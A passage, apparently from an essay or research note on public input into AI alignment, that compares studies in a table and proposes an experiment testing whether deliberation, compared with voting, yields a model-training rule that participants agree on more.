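| Huang and colleagues | No, they voted | A list of principles | A trained model |
| Anthis and colleagues | Some did, with AI agents | Budgets | Nobody |

The missing experiment could reuse the design of Huang and colleagues. One group would vote on a balance rule without discussion. A similar group would deliberate about difficult cases before writing its own version. The researchers would train a model on each rule and keep everything else the same. Both groups would also record how they want the model to answer prompts that neither had discussed, including some where readings A and B conflict. If deliberation settles the meaning of the rule, people in the second group should agree with each other about those prompts more than people in the first, and their model's answers should match their wishes more closely.
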